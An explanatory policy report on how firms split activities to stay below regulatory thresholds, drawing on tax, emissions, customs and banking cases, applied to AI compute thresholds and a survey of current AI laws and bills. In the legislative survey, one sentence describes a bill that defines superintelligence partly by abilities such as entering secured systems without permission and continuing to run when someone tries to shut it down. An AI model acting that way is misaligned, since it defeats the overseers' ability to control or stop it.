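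The size of this effect depends on how much the researcher smooths the data. With heavy smoothing it disappears, because each estimate blends companies from both sides of the threshold. At Onji's preferred setting, the rise in the share of companies just below the threshold was significant only at the 10 per cent level, though the result was stronger with less smoothing. He also ran the tests on data from 1998 and 2000, when there was no threshold at 500 million yen, and found no change at that point. The published article, Onji (2009), again attributes the clustering to companies' responses to the tax.

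To see whether companies had split, Onji then looked at 7,619 subsidiaries that 1,842 parent companies founded between 1985 and 1998. The share of new subsidiaries with sales below 500 million yen rose when the tax arrived and fell when the government made the simplified scheme less generous, as one would expect if groups were dividing their businesses to save tax. After allowing for industry, region and economic growth, Onji estimated that tax was the reason for 10.7 to 12.7 per cent of the new companies founded between July 1988 and March 1991.

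In November 1988, for example, five months before the tax took effect, the trucking group S-Line founded a subsidiary with the same company representative, telephone number and address as another of its companies. The two had combined sales of 529 million yen, so as one company they would have exceeded the 500 million yen threshold. Japan already had rules against dividing a company for tax reasons, but according to Onji, companies could easily arrange the split to avoid them.

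Most of the response came within a year and a half of the tax taking effect. It began to decline in late 1990, before the government tightened the scheme, which Onji attributes to groups having already separated the parts that were cheapest to separate. Groups often separated their transport divisions because these could run fairly independently of production. The response was clear among groups with small parent companies but not significant among those with large parents. The evidence on industries was weaker, since those with more tax to save did not consistently split more, perhaps because their businesses were harder to divide.

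### Carbon rules and firms with several plants

No study of this quality appears to exist for the coverage thresholds of emissions schemes. These include the EU ETS's 20 MW test, its limit of 5,000 gross tonnage for ships, and the American programmes that cover generators from 25 MW, a threshold the EPA reviewed before choosing 25,000 tonnes for its own reporting programme. It's therefore unknown how many operators install a 19 MW boiler, or several boilers on separate sites, to stay out of these schemes.

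Restructuring is hard to detect partly because a scheme collects data mainly from the plants it covers, while a bunching estimate needs data from plants on both sides of the threshold. Equipment also comes in standard sizes, so a cluster of 24 MW turbines might only reflect what manufacturers sell. A convincing study would compare the sizes of new equipment before and after a threshold took effect, and check which neighbouring units had the same owner. Evidence on ships would build up especially slowly, because most of the fleet will date from before the rule for years to come.

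There is better evidence that firms with several plants move activity between them in response to a threshold. *EU ETS, free allocations and activity level thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2014) studied cement makers, which received free allowances under the EU ETS. From 2013, a plant received its full allocation only if its output in the previous year had been at least half its historical level. Below that level it lost half its allocation, and it lost more below a quarter and again below a tenth. Because reaching the threshold brought a benefit, firms had a reason to raise a plant's output to that level.

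The researchers relied mainly on regional cement use to estimate how much clinker, the main ingredient of cement, 246 plants would have produced in 2012 without the rule. They concluded that the thresholds led firms to produce an extra 5.8 million tonnes of clinker, which caused 5.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, about 5 per cent of the sector's total. In the countries where demand had collapsed, 42 plants should have lost allowances, but only 20 did.

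Firms exported some of the extra clinker and put more of it into their cement. Others moved production from busy plants to idle ones. These were changes in real production, so the firms did not need to divide plants or falsify figures. In 2011, emissions at one company's three plants in Spain were 42, 57 and 68 per cent of their historical levels. In 2012 they were 50, 46 and 56 per cent. On this measure a plant needed about 45 per cent to receive its full allocation, so all three now qualified. Cement executives also confirmed the practice in interviews. The estimated totals depend heavily on the counterfactual, but the interviews and the plant figures both support the explanation that firms adjusted production to qualify.

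American power companies may have done something similar below a reporting threshold. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) examines fossil-fuel power plants between 2004 and 2018. The national reporting programme, which began in 2010, has a 25,000-ton threshold, but the government already held emissions data on power plants of all sizes. After the programme began, emissions per megawatt-hour fell by 7 per cent at covered plants relative to uncovered ones, and by 10 per cent at those owned by publicly traded companies.

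But where a company owned plants on both sides of the threshold, the emissions rate at its uncovered plants rose by 25 to 56 per cent. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that companies find disclosure burdensome and shift emissions to plants that don't have to report. Their working paper doesn't show that owners built smaller plants or divided existing ones. The rate can also rise because a plant burns dirtier fuel or runs less efficiently, so it doesn't directly measure electricity production moving between plants. Still, the programme only required reports, so publicity alone may have caused the shift.

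### What to expect from a few large AI developers

The cost of splitting is the most useful starting point for predicting whether AI developers will split training runs. Japanese groups separated the parts of their businesses that were easiest to separate. A training run is very easy to divide into successive jobs, since it already stops and restarts when chips fail. If a law counted each job separately, the cost of splitting in the invented example would fall from $4 million to almost nothing, and the gain from splitting would rise from $0.9 million to nearly $4.9 million. Splitting a run between distant sites or separate companies should cost more, so fewer developers would find it worthwhile.

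Developers could also respond quickly. S-Line had its new subsidiary in place before the tax took effect, and an AI developer can reschedule computing jobs much faster than a trucking company can incorporate a subsidiary. If a government waits to see whether developers split their runs before it writes an aggregation rule, the rule will probably come too late for the first models the law was supposed to cover.

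It's harder to say which developers would split their training runs. The Japanese evidence suggests the smaller ones, because a fixed saving matters more to them, and smaller developers are also more likely to split in the invented example when the overhead rises with the budget. But the Japanese companies were saving $10,000 to $25,000 a year in tax. If a compute law could delay the release of a very profitable model, its developer might gain far more from splitting than any of the firms in these studies did. Delay also mattered to the solar developers, who gave up real capacity partly to avoid a slow approval process.

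Close scrutiny of leading developers should make someone more likely to notice a split training run, and investors in listed companies may object to one. But the power plant study suggests that scrutiny has limits, since owners scrutinized for some of their plants apparently let emissions rise at the others. Journalists and regulators can likewise watch a developer's flagship model closely and still know little about a smaller model that the developer later trains further.

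Bunching estimates won't help an AI regulator much. Liu and colleagues had millions of observations, but only ten or twenty models might be near a compute threshold. If three of them were just below it, that could easily be a coincidence. The regulator would have to investigate individual cases, looking for evidence like S-Line's shared address and telephone number.

The percentages in these studies don't carry over to AI either. In Japan, Onji estimated that splitting accounted for only 3.4 per cent of the revenue the government lost through its special treatment of small businesses. A tax authority can absorb a loss of that size because it collects from many firms. If only five developers are training models above a compute threshold, one successful split could leave the most capable model outside the law.

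## How do laws stop one activity from being counted as several?

An official who discovers that two companies share an address and a telephone number, as S-Line's trucking companies did, still needs a legal ground for counting them as one. Laws against splitting provide three grounds, each requiring different proof. Under a connection rule, the official only has to show that the companies work together in practice, for example by using the same lorries to serve the same customers. Under a control rule, the official has to show that the same people run both companies. Under a purpose rule, the official has to show that someone divided the business to stay below the threshold.

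Firms can work on one product without sharing an owner, and one owner can run unrelated businesses.

### Connection between places

Under the US Clean Air Act, a "major source" of air pollution needs an operating permit, and the usual threshold is 100 tons of a pollutant a year. Horder (2012), in *Scope of the Single Source Doctrine*, sets out three conditions for treating several operations as one source. They must have the same industrial classification code, stand on contiguous or adjacent land, and be under common control. If they fail any one of these conditions, their emissions are counted separately.

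Summit Petroleum Corporation owned both a plant that removed hydrogen sulphide from natural gas and the wells that supplied it. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Vacates EPA's Determination Over Agency's Interpretation of Adjacent*, the wells lay between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, and Summit didn't own the land in between. Justia's *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. U.S. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2012) reports that the plant alone could emit just under 100 tons a year, so adding a few wells and gas flares could easily take the total over the threshold.

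The only issue in court was whether the sites were adjacent. The EPA had decided in 2009 that they were. As Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Vacates EPA Aggregation of Gas Facilities as Illogical* explains, the agency had never set a maximum distance for adjacency, and it relied on the wells and the plant depending on each other and together making a single product. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected this reasoning in a 2–1 decision. The majority held that "adjacent" refers to physical distance, so a working relationship can't make distant sites adjacent. The court sent the case back to the EPA to decide whether the sites were close enough to be adjacent in the ordinary sense.

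Summit may not have split anything, since companies drill wells where the gas is. The EPA showed that the wells and the plant were connected, but it lost because the regulation required them to be near each other. The agency's greenhouse gas reporting rules avoid this problem by defining a company's wells in one basin as a single facility. In 2016 the EPA rewrote the definition of "adjacent" for onshore oil and gas, which now covers sites that share equipment and are within a quarter of a mile of each other. Summit's nearest flare was about half a mile from its plant.

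The European Court of Justice reached the opposite result in a similar case, because the EU definition of an installation refers to a technical connection. The European Commission's *Guidance on allocation for mergers and splits* (2019) describes the case, which concerned a power station whose coal store was about 800 metres away, across a public road. The court held that the two formed one installation, because a conveyor belt linked them and the power station couldn't run without the store. But according to the guidance, moving materials by lorry on a public road would not normally count as a technical connection. An operator could therefore weaken the case for treating two sites as one installation by replacing a conveyor with lorries, if it could afford to.

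A compute law that applied to a "site" or "facility" could face the same problem the EPA did. Two data centres in different states can train one model together, but a court might well refuse to call them a single site. A drafter who wants to count them together should specify in the law that data centres are linked by contributing to the same model.

### Connection between stages

Another part of the Clean Air Act, New Source Review, deals with work divided over time. A company needs a permit before it builds a major source of pollution or makes a major change to one, and the permit may require expensive pollution controls. For a change to an existing plant, the company first calculates how much the project alone would add to emissions. It then includes other increases and decreases at the plant over a five-year period, but only if the project's increase is "significant".

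For nitrogen oxides, a significant increase is 40 tons a year. Suppose a company plans an expansion that would add 45 tons a year but presents it as three changes of 15 tons each. None of the three is significant, so the company never has to do the five-year calculation that would have added them together. A cumulative total doesn't prevent splitting if a firm can avoid the test that triggers it.

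To prevent this, the EPA combines changes that are "substantially related", a test it calls project aggregation. The EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018) lists signs that changes are related: the company probably planned them together, in the same investment project or engineering study, and they happen close together in time and affect equipment that works together. Changes can also be related if one could operate alone but would bring much less benefit without the other. Changes to two production lines that make different products and share no equipment will usually not be related.

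The EPA treats timing only as evidence of whether changes are related. It presumes that changes three or more years apart are unrelated, but it doesn't presume that simultaneous changes are related. It measures the gap using each change's approval date or, if there was no permit, the date construction started. Evidence that the company was carrying out one investment in phases would probably overcome the presumption that the changes are unrelated. The EPA chose three years partly because industrial plants plan major work in cycles. Electric utilities, for example, schedule major turbine shutdowns every four or five years.

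A developer who divides one training run into three successive jobs is much like the company with three 15-ton changes. The developer has one plan and probably one budget, and the first job is worth much less without the other two. By the EPA's indicators, the jobs are clearly related. But the three-year presumption fits compute less well, because an old job still contributes to what a model can do.

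Aggregation can also go too far, as in a case the EPA considered in 1993 about a Minnesota research site owned by the manufacturer 3M. Managers there might have conceived and funded each research project separately, but a memorandum suggested looking at the site's research activity as a whole because all the projects served its "overall basic purpose". The EPA later rejected that reasoning, since it would make almost any two activities at a company related if both helped it make a profit. Similarly, all of an AI laboratory's experiments serve the aim of building better models, so a law that used this aim as the connection would add up dozens of unrelated training runs.

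The main weakness of project aggregation is uncertainty. In 2006 the EPA proposed writing the test into its regulations, but it found a clear line too hard to draw. It published the test as an interpretation in January 2009, then suspended it the next month after an environmental group asked the agency to reconsider. In 2010 the EPA proposed revoking the interpretation, but in 2018 it brought the interpretation into effect. State agencies with their own approved programmes can still use a different approach, and the EPA accepts that some cases will remain unclear.

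A small change to a plant often needs a minor permit, so an environmental regulator may have a file on each of the three 15-ton changes and be able to see that they belong together. A compute regulator will have no such records to compare if developers file nothing for jobs below the threshold.

### Common control, and plants that divide

Control is usually easier to document than connection, because ownership and voting rights appear in company registers and contracts, but it still needs a definition. In 2018 the EPA decided that a Pennsylvania landfill and a separate company's plant for processing the landfill's gas were not under common control. It limited control to the power to dictate decisions that affect compliance with air pollution rules. Under that definition, one business can depend on another for all its supplies without being controlled by it.

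A control rule therefore misses companies that cooperate under a contract. If two independent developers agree to take turns training one model, neither controls the other, so the rule counts their training separately. The rule can also group unrelated activities, such as those of two subsidiaries that share only a parent.

The EU Emissions Trading System uses control differently when an installation divides. The European Commission's guidance on mergers and splits defines a split as dividing one installation into two or more with separate permits and different operators. The national authority is supposed to examine the corporate group's structure to make sure one operator isn't running both parts. But the rules allow a split between two companies in the same group.

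The group gains no free allowances from such a split. Suppose a plant receives 90,000 free allowances a year, 60,000 for one production line and 30,000 for another. If the lines become separate installations, the authority recalculates their past output as if they had always been separate. One then receives 60,000 allowances and the other 30,000, so the total is still 90,000. The authority doesn't have to find out why the group divided the plant, because the rule removes the gain in every case. The European Commission's *Guidance on Monitoring and Reporting in Relation to the Free Allocation Rules* (2024) keeps the requirement that output figures after a split add up to those before it.

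This protects the number of free allowances but not the scheme's coverage. If one of the new parts falls outside the trading system, the guidance doesn't treat the division as a split, so the ordinary rules on changes in output apply. Whether a part can fall outside the system depends on the rule for adding up fuel-burning units.

A compute law could carry past activity forward in a similar way. If a developer transferred a half-trained model to a sister company, the operations already used to train it would count toward the new owner's total. The regulator would need a record of the transfer but no evidence of motive.

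### Purpose, and the carbon border

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2023) created the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods abroad. The mechanism first exempted consignments worth up to €150, which gave importers a reason to bring goods in as many small parcels. Since January 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (2025) has instead exempted an importer of iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers or cement if its combined imports of these goods are no more than 50 tonnes in a calendar year.

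Under the new exemption, a single importer gains nothing by splitting consignments. If a company brings in 60 tonnes of steel in thirty loads, all thirty count towards its total. Because that total exceeds 50 tonnes, the company is liable for the emissions from all 60, not just the last 10. It still has a strong reason to split the order between two companies, each of which could import 30 tonnes and remain exempt. The regulation does not add together the imports of companies in the same group.

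The EU's carbon border regulation relies on an anti-avoidance clause. A national authority must disregard an arrangement if one of its main purposes was to stay below 50 tonnes and it is "non-genuine", meaning the importer had no valid commercial reason for it. The regulation also lists artificial splitting of imports as a form of circumvention.

Suppose a wholesaler has always bought 60 tonnes a year through one company. In December it sets up a second company with no staff or premises, and the next year each company buys 30 tonnes. The authority would have a good case for counting the 60 tonnes together. But if the second company had its own warehouse and its own customers in another country, the wholesaler could point to a commercial reason for it, even if it also wanted to stay under the threshold. An importer with good advice may be able to arrange such a reason in advance.

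Finding the wholesaler could be as hard as proving its purpose. Customs authorities send import data to the Commission, which gives national authorities a list of importers above 45 tonnes, or 90 per cent of the 50-tonne threshold. This helps them spot importers about to exceed the threshold, but two companies with 30 tonnes each won't be on the list. The Commission must also carry out a risk analysis at least once a year, which might reveal new companies that share an address or a supplier.

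The penalties give importers some reason for caution. An arrangement found to be non-genuine counts as a serious infringement, and an appeal doesn't delay the decision's effect. But an importer who exceeds the threshold by no more than 10 per cent may receive a reduced penalty, which allows for honest mistakes.

The regulation also allows the Commission to respond to splitting without proving that anyone did it. Each year the Commission checks whether the exemption leaves out more than 1 per cent of the emissions in the imported goods. If enough importers divided their orders among small companies, the exempt share would rise and the Commission might have to lower the threshold. It changes the threshold only if the new figure would differ from the current one by more than 15 tonnes, so the first possible cut would be from 50 tonnes to 30. Such a cut would also bring in small importers who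 had done nothing wrong.

The 50-tonne exemption is too new for anyone to know how well the clause works. EU governments are already seeking stronger powers against other kinds of avoidance. The Brussels Times' *EU raises stakes with expanded carbon border system to curb loopholes* reports that they want the Commission to be able to act against "deceptive practices" in reporting by high-risk companies.

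### Purpose as a crime: cash deposits

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Treasury regulations require a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. If a customer deposits $9,000 in cash in the morning and another $9,000 in the afternoon, the bank must report $18,000, regardless of why the customer made two deposits.

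But if the customer makes the second deposit the next day or at another bank, no bank's daily total includes both deposits. Since 1986, federal law has therefore made it a crime to structure transactions in order to evade the report. The offence can cover any number of days and banks, and prosecutors don't have to show that the money came from crime.

*Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned what a defendant had to know to be guilty of structuring. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When staff told him that the casino would have to report a large cash payment, he went to several banks and bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The trial judge told the jury that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was illegal.

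The Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished only "willful" violations, and the majority held that this required proof that he knew his conduct was unlawful. The majority argued that people can keep transactions small for reasons that aren't obviously wicked. A shopkeeper might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week to make a tax audit less likely. The dissenting judges thought that someone who deliberately evades a known reporting duty has shown enough bad intent.

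Within months, Congress sided with the dissent and removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring. Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew about the reporting duty and acted to evade it, which is essentially what Ratzlaf's trial judge had said.

The evidence of structuring is often a pattern of deposits just under $10,000, which honest businesses also produce. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service seized more than $35,000 from the account of Terry Dehko, a Michigan grocer. He had a good reason to make frequent small deposits, because his insurance covered cash losses only up to $10,000. The government later dropped the case. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring investigations and found that the money was legal in about nine in ten of the cases where its source could be determined. A 2019 law restricts such seizures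 to cases where the money came from crime or the structuring concealed another crime.

A company spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run will have lawyers, so it could hardly claim, as a bank customer might, not to know about a compute threshold. But training jobs often stop and restart for unrelated reasons, so a series of them below the threshold may be even weaker evidence of motive than a grocer's deposits. The best evidence would be an internal message or plan that gave the threshold as the reason for splitting the run, and a regulator seldom sees those without an informant or the power to demand documents.

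### How Britain moved away from proving purpose

British tax law on divided businesses originally depended partly on motive. A couple running a bed-and-breakfast might have one of them sell the rooms and the other the breakfasts, so that each one's turnover stayed below the VAT threshold. The tax authority could direct that the couple be treated as one business, but only if avoiding registration was one of the main reasons for the arrangement.

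Parliament removed that condition in 1997. The VAT Act 1994 now lets the authority act against an "artificial separation" of business activities, and requires it to consider how closely the people involved are bound by financial, economic and organisational links. An official can look for shared premises, staff or bank accounts, and doesn't have to show what the couple intended. Use of the power is still open to dispute, because "artificial" has no precise meaning and families often share premises for ordinary reasons. A direction also can't recover past tax, because it takes effect no earlier than the day the authority makes it.

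That delay is acceptable for a bed-and-breakfast, which will go on trading and paying tax. It would matter much more for a dangerous AI model, because the developer might have released it before the regulator made its direction.

### What a regulator with little information can prove

| | Connection | Control | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Project aggregation, EU installations | "Common control" in US air permits | Carbon border clause, bank structuring |
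| Usual evidence | Engineering plans, shared equipment, timing | Company registers, contracts | Internal messages, timing, lack of another reason |
| False positives | Few if the law names the right connection, many if it uses a vague common aim | Unrelated activities of one owner | Honest firms whose behaviour looks like avoidance |
| Cases it misses | Parts whose link the law doesn't recognise | Independent firms working together | Splits with a plausible commercial reason |
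| Legal certainty | Moderate, with disputes at the margin | High where ownership is clear | Low, since the outcome depends on motive |
| Burden of proof | Substantial, because the firm holds most of the records | Light | Heavy, and heaviest in a criminal case |

A purpose rule is hardest to use for a regulator with little information. The regulator would have to suspect a split, connect the parts and then rule out every innocent explanation, mostly from documents that the developer holds. Such a rule makes sense as a backstop for arrangements that the drafter didn't foresee, and the threat of a penalty may deter some developers.

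Control of the training jobs is the easiest fact to prove from outside, but a test based on control alone would add together the compute used for a company's unrelated models. Adding up only connected jobs gives the right total, but the regulator often doesn't know which jobs trained the same model, although the developer does.

The most practical approach is probably to presume connection from common control. If the regulator showed that companies under common control ran several large jobs within a certain period, the law would treat those jobs as one training run unless the developer showed that they trained separate models. An honest developer should be able to show this fairly easily from its training records. The EPA's three-year presumption instead favours the firm, which is reasonable when the agency may already hold permits for the separate changes.

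This presumption would still miss independent companies that train one model together. The law would also need to require companies to declare where a partly trained model came from, so that their training runs could be linked even if they have different owners.

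## What do today's AI compute thresholds cover, and is compute the right measure?

The main AI laws with compute thresholds set them at 10^25 or 10^26 operations and count compute per model rather than per job. The three jobs of 4 × 10^25 operations in the opening example would therefore count together, at least if one developer ran all three. The laws differ mostly in whom they bind and what a developer must do after crossing the threshold.

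### The laws already passed

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious harm on a European scale. Its provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

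California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model and "has used, or intends to use" that much compute. Including intended compute makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting a training run. A developer that plans 1.2 × 10^26 operations in three jobs is covered when the first job begins, although a regulator might find the plan hard to prove.

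SB 53 puts lighter duties on frontier developers with lower revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines these as developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

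New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a federal draft largely shares the three state laws' definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. All three states have enacted their laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Similar bills are pending in other states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

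| Law | Level, in operations | Counted unit | Who is bound | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23, as an indication | Model | Provider | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Duties began in August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | More than 10^25 | Model | Provider | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Duties began in August 2025 |
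| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Model, with the developer's later modifications | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Model reports and incident reports, plus a risk framework for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Model | Largely as in California | Risk framework, model reports, incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
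| Illinois SB 315 | Largely as in California | Model | Largely as in California | Risk framework, model reports, incident reports | Enacted in 2026 |

The US federal government had a compute threshold before any state did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. It also set a separate threshold for large computing clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly but never finalized it. President Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

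### What Congress has in front of it

Congress has not replaced the order with a law. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in late September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that senators might fail to introduce a joint bill before the November elections. Democrats then won both chambers. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), AP expects them to try again in January, though President Trump has bristled at anything that could slow the industry. For now, the main federal commitment is a voluntary accord that leading technology companies signed with Trump in September.

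The most detailed proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), it has been in committee since 23 July, with the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan listed first among its sponsors. Like SB 53, it starts at 10^26 operations, but it then sorts developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer, counted with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $50 million over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

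The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the duties that each tier adds. All frontier developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers also need a risk framework, a yearly audit and an entry in a federal register. Very large developers must also keep a licensed outside organization permanently engaged to assess how well they control their risks.

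Because of these tiers, crossing 10^26 adds less paperwork than it would under a single threshold. But the compute threshold also limits the bill's strongest power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The order can only cover frontier models, so it could not apply to a developer that kept its count below 10^26.

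The bill probably won't pass in its present form. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

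The AI company Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The framework would apply to developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, hire an independent evaluator and publish a risk report at least every six months.

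Anthropic has since shown members of Congress a draft bill, the AEGIS Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft has a lower compute threshold than the FRONTIER Act, but Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who found it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than that act.

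| Proposal | Level, in operations | Who would be bound | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | All frontier developers, in three tiers by revenue and spending | Reports for all, framework and audit for large developers, continuing outside assessment for very large ones | In committee, under revision |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | Developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Testing, risk reports, independent evaluation, security | Policy proposal |
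| Draft AEGIS Act | More than 10^25 | Developers of frontier models | Testing, safety plans, outside evaluation, incident reports | Private draft |
| Great American AI Act | More than 10^26 | Frontier developers above a revenue level | Risk framework, model reports, incident reports | Draft |

An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also uses a compute threshold. It would require every developer above the threshold to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

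Some of the newest bills define what they restrict by capabilities rather than compute. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The Act identifies superintelligence by abilities such as speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission or continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill against models capable of improving themselves.

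### How the criteria combine

Whether a developer is covered depends heavily on the tests that accompany the compute threshold, as three hypothetical developers illustrate. Developer A trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, earns $600 million a year from AI and spends $400 million on research. Developer B uses 2 × 10^26 operations and spends $1.5 billion a year, but has no revenue yet. Developer C is a start-up that uses 2 × 10^25 operations, earns $10 million and spends $200 million on research. All three offer their models in Europe.

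| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 | No | Basic duties | No |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Basic duties | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Yes | Yes | No |

Developer B has the most powerful model of the three, but it escapes the heavier American duties because it hasn't sold anything. It would have spent $4.5 billion over 36 months, well above the $1 billion needed for the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier, but the Act also requires a developer to pass a revenue test. Anthropic's framework accepts either revenue or spending, so it would cover a laboratory that spends heavily but has yet to release a product. Accepting either one is better if the purpose is to oversee dangerous models before release.

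### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter. In their scheme, a threshold picks out the models that deserve a closer look, and tests of each model then help determine which safeguards it needs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law along these lines in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It would require a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the government could block a release based on the results.

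Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year. Fifty are above the threshold, and four are dangerous, including three of the fifty. The regulator examines 50 models instead of 1,000 and finds three of the four dangerous ones. Testing the 47 harmless models wastes some time and money, but the fourth dangerous model is released untested. Many false alarms are acceptable in a filter if the test is cheap, but many misses are not, because nothing later in the process corrects them.

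The practical argument for compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when the model has no users to count and no abilities to measure. A high threshold also exempts most small developers without their having to prove anything.

The number of models above a fixed threshold changes quickly, however. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (90 per cent ranges). They also expected each year to add more models than the last.

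By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, had counted a little over 30 models above 10^25 operations. From then on, developers would have to add about 21 a year to reach the bottom of the forecast range and nearly 80 a year to reach the top. That count is now old, and many developers don't publish their training compute, so it's too early to say which end of the range is closer. The leading models have since reached about 10^27 operations, about 100 times the EU's threshold of 10^25, which was the frontier when the EU chose it.

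Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier and includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would keep the regulator's workload steady. With leading models at 10^27, the threshold would now be 10^26, the same as in the American laws. If the leading models reached 10^28, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and a new model of 5 × 10^26 would be exempt even though it would be no safer than such a model is today.

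### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

In the best-known academic critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes fast, so a fixed threshold will probably miss the models it is meant to catch. She notes, for example, that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

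That example is weaker evidence against compute than it looks. At six operations per parameter per token, Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 to train on 15 trillion. The newer model has about 1/22 as many parameters but used about a fifth of the compute, so compute is a much less misleading measure of the pair than size. It still ranks them in the wrong order, because the developer of the better model had better data and methods and so needed less compute.

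This kind of progress weakens a threshold over time. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^27 operations to produce today, and the compute needed halves every year. After three years it takes 1.25 × 10^26, still above the American threshold. After four it takes about 6 × 10^25, and a developer could produce it without crossing the threshold or splitting the training run.

Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a related objection in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier state bill with a threshold of 10^26. He warned in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for not considering where a system was used.

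A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same number. He hadn't necessarily changed his mind, because SB 1047 would have imposed safety requirements and exposed developers to lawsuits over them, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report. A crude measure does less harm when exceeding the threshold means writing a report than when it means delaying a product.

Biden's order partly addressed the point about specialized models by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences. Drafters can set a lower threshold for a field where the danger is already known, but not for one whose danger nobody has thought of.

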